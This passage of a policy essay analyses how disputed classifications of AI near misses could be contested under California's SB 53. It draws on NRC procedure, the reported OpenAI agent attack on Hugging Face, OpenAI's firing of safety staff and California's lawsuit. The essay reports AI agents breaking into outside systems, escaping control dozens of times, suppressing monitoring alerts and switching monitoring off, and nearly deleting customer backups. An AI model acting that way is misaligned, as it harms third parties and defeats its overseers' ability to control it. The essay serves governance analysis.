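Such a procedure can become a contest between two risk models, which the side with more analysts will tend to win. The NRC limits this by not letting operators appeal its choice of modelling assumptions, provided its staff explained that choice when the operator disagreed. An operator who thinks the agency overestimates how often a backup pump fails therefore has to win that argument at the conference. This saves time, but nobody reconsiders the assumptions on appeal, even though they often decide the result.

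A better way to narrow the dispute would be to require each side to redo its calculation with the other's assumptions. In the plastic bag case, a company using a median reaction time of 0.7 seconds finds a 33% chance of contact, and a regulator using 0.9 seconds finds 65%. If each can reproduce the other's figure, they disagree only about the reaction time, and the adjudicator can ask for evidence on that alone.

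Only the operator can appeal an NRC finding, and only to argue that it is too severe. People who live near the plant can watch the conference, but they can't appeal to have a white finding raised to yellow. For AI near misses, appeals to raise a classification matter more than appeals to lower it.

### What outsiders can do in California

The affected party may not know anything happened. Hugging Face could disclose the July break-in because it had detected the intrusion itself. But if an engineer stopped an agent before it destroyed a customer's backups, the customer would have nothing to detect. Even a customer who found out would struggle to sue, because a negligence claim generally requires an injury.

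Members of the public can report a critical safety incident through the portal run by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but they have to explain why the event qualifies. An outsider can rarely do that well, since the only category that doesn't require actual harm depends on whether a model deceived its developer. Cal OES can also ignore the public's reports. The text of SB 53 on the legal research site Counsel Stack requires the office to send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed each year, starting in 2027. Someone who reported an event probably couldn't tell from the summary how the office had judged it.

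Outside researchers can challenge only what a company publishes or lets them see. OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If OpenAI classified the May activity as harmless, the investigators had no chance to contest that classification.

The developer has no formal way to contest an outside judgment either. METR and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, and no procedure exists for deciding who is right. The lack of a procedure has little effect on Anthropic, since METR's view has no legal force.

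The Office of Emergency Services has little power when it suspects that a company has wrongly failed to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies need investigative powers, because the details that matter often become clear only after a serious event. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing on the hack that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Only the attorney general can sue over violations of SB 53, for up to $1 million each. A customer or researcher who thinks a company should have reported something can only try to persuade the attorney general to act.

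OpenAI itself has called for a tougher law. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company opposed SB 53 before its models attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether employees can object

Of those who might contest a classification, an employee is the most likely to know about a near miss that her company has ruled harmless. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, calls the bill's whistleblower protections "enhanced". But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

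The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety researcher but not an engineer who stops an agent from deleting a customer's backups, even though the engineer is the best witness to what the agent was about to do. A covered employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company broke the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Most near misses are too small to meet the second condition. The first condition doesn't help much, because a company that isn't required to report an event doesn't break the reporting rule by calling it harmless.

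In California, a covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This is also a counterfactual judgment, and the law puts the heavier burden of proof on the company, which holds the records.

In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told the press an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive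 information. OpenAI did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking to the press concerns about monitoring the company's Astra model, and add that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

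OpenAI disputes this version, saying in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons it can't publish without exposing more confidential information, or it may have applied its rules more strictly to people whose work embarrassed it. None of the three is known to have lost their job for disputing the classification of a particular event, so the case is only indirect evidence about near misses.

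The case is better evidence about what other employees will do. The three wrote that the way OpenAI handled and explained their dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". That is only their impression, but fear would be a reasonable reaction even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rules will probably talk to METR less. SB 53 may not help her, since it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

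OpenAI had adopted a policy against retaliation in 2024, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that the company's non-disclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. After the 2026 dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

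The NRC has a stronger process for disagreements among its own staff. If they can't agree on how to screen a finding, the agency must convene a review board, and a senior official has to approve the outcome. An inspector who thinks a colleague has dismissed something serious can therefore have the dispute reviewed. An AI company could adopt the same rule without waiting for a law. Under that rule, a single objection to the on-call staff's advice at OpenAI in June would have been enough to bring the test before senior people.

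### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, three months after a state official said that the Hugging Face hack fell short of SB 53's threshold. The suit relies on older, broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A state can use these laws without showing that the event fitted any of SB 53's four categories or that a catastrophe was close.

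Bonta argues that the hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). He says OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed, and ignored clear signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Foreseeability depends on what a company should have expected, so an earlier near miss is useful evidence of it, whatever the company called the event at the time. OpenAI's technical report describes the 27 June alert and the advice to let the test continue.

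The suit also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When the attorney general demanded details, OpenAI allegedly sent "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the figure is right, the state learned it through an investigation that followed a public scandal rather than through the reporting law. Under SB 53, none of those events would count as loss of control unless someone died or was hurt.

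OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. That is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and no court has yet tested either account.

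The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Losing those profits and having to change its practices would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

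Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a research report, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information get more scrutiny than those that don't. The suit partly supports this warning, although Bonta also complains that OpenAI shared too little.

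### Rules for an AI dispute

Giving everyone the right to demand a ruling would overwhelm an agency that may already face tens of thousands of incidents. The agency could reserve that right for people the incident put at risk, employees with direct knowledge of it, and auditors. Anyone else could send in evidence, and the agency would decide whether to act on it. But customers can't demand a ruling on an incident they never hear about. A developer should therefore have to tell outsiders when its agent has entered their systems, or when someone has had to stop the agent from damaging their data, even if the developer considers the incident harmless.

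When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the earlier example, an agent deleted the backups in 12 of 40 reruns, and the 95% interval ran from about 18% to 45%. If the threshold is 40%, a regulator who has to show that the true rate is above it will fail, and so will a developer who has to show that the rate is below it. It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden, since it holds the model and can run it another 400 times. Placing the burden there matters even more when records are missing, because otherwise a developer could win by deleting them.

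Deadlines need to be much shorter than in the nuclear industry, because a developer may retire the model within days, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. As soon as someone files a challenge, the developer should have to preserve the logs, the model and the tools. A first ruling could follow within, say, 30 days, with more time for cases that need new reruns.

An event should stay reportable while its classification is disputed. If an objection suspended the report, a company could delay its reports for months by objecting to every classification. A regulator can instead list the event as "disputed" and correct the record later. This does some harm to a company whose objection turns out to be right, but the harm is small when the report is confidential, as it is in California.

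The losing party should be able to record a short dissent that names the assumption they reject. If dissenters in several companies' near-miss cases all questioned the same simulated storage service, that would be a good reason to examine it. If the details are confidential, the adjudicator could publish the disputed assumption without the logs.

The hardest choice is whether a report can count against the company in court. Suppose reporting an event adds an expected legal cost *L*, whether or not the event was really a near miss. In the earlier formula, the company's threshold for reporting rises from *F*/(*F* + *M*) to

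(*F* + *L*)/(*F* + *M*)

For the developer whose losses from a miss and a false alarm are equal, the threshold was 50%. If *L* is half of *F*, the threshold rises to 75%. If *L* equals *F*, it rises to 100%, and the developer gains nothing by reporting even an event it is sure about. Concealment also carries legal risks, which lower the threshold, but only if someone is likely to discover the concealment.

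The American device rule partly addresses this problem. Under it, a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the event, and the manufacturer may deny that the device did. A plaintiff may still try to use the report as evidence that the company knew of a danger. Federal law goes further for accident investigations by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages while leaving the underlying facts available.

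The same division would suit AI near misses. A court would not see the company's classification or the adjudicator's ruling, but it could see the logs, the alerts and what staff did about them. California could still have sued OpenAI under such a rule, using the June alert and the decision to continue the test. A company could call an event a near miss without giving plaintiffs a statement to use against it, but reporting the event would not keep the facts out of evidence.
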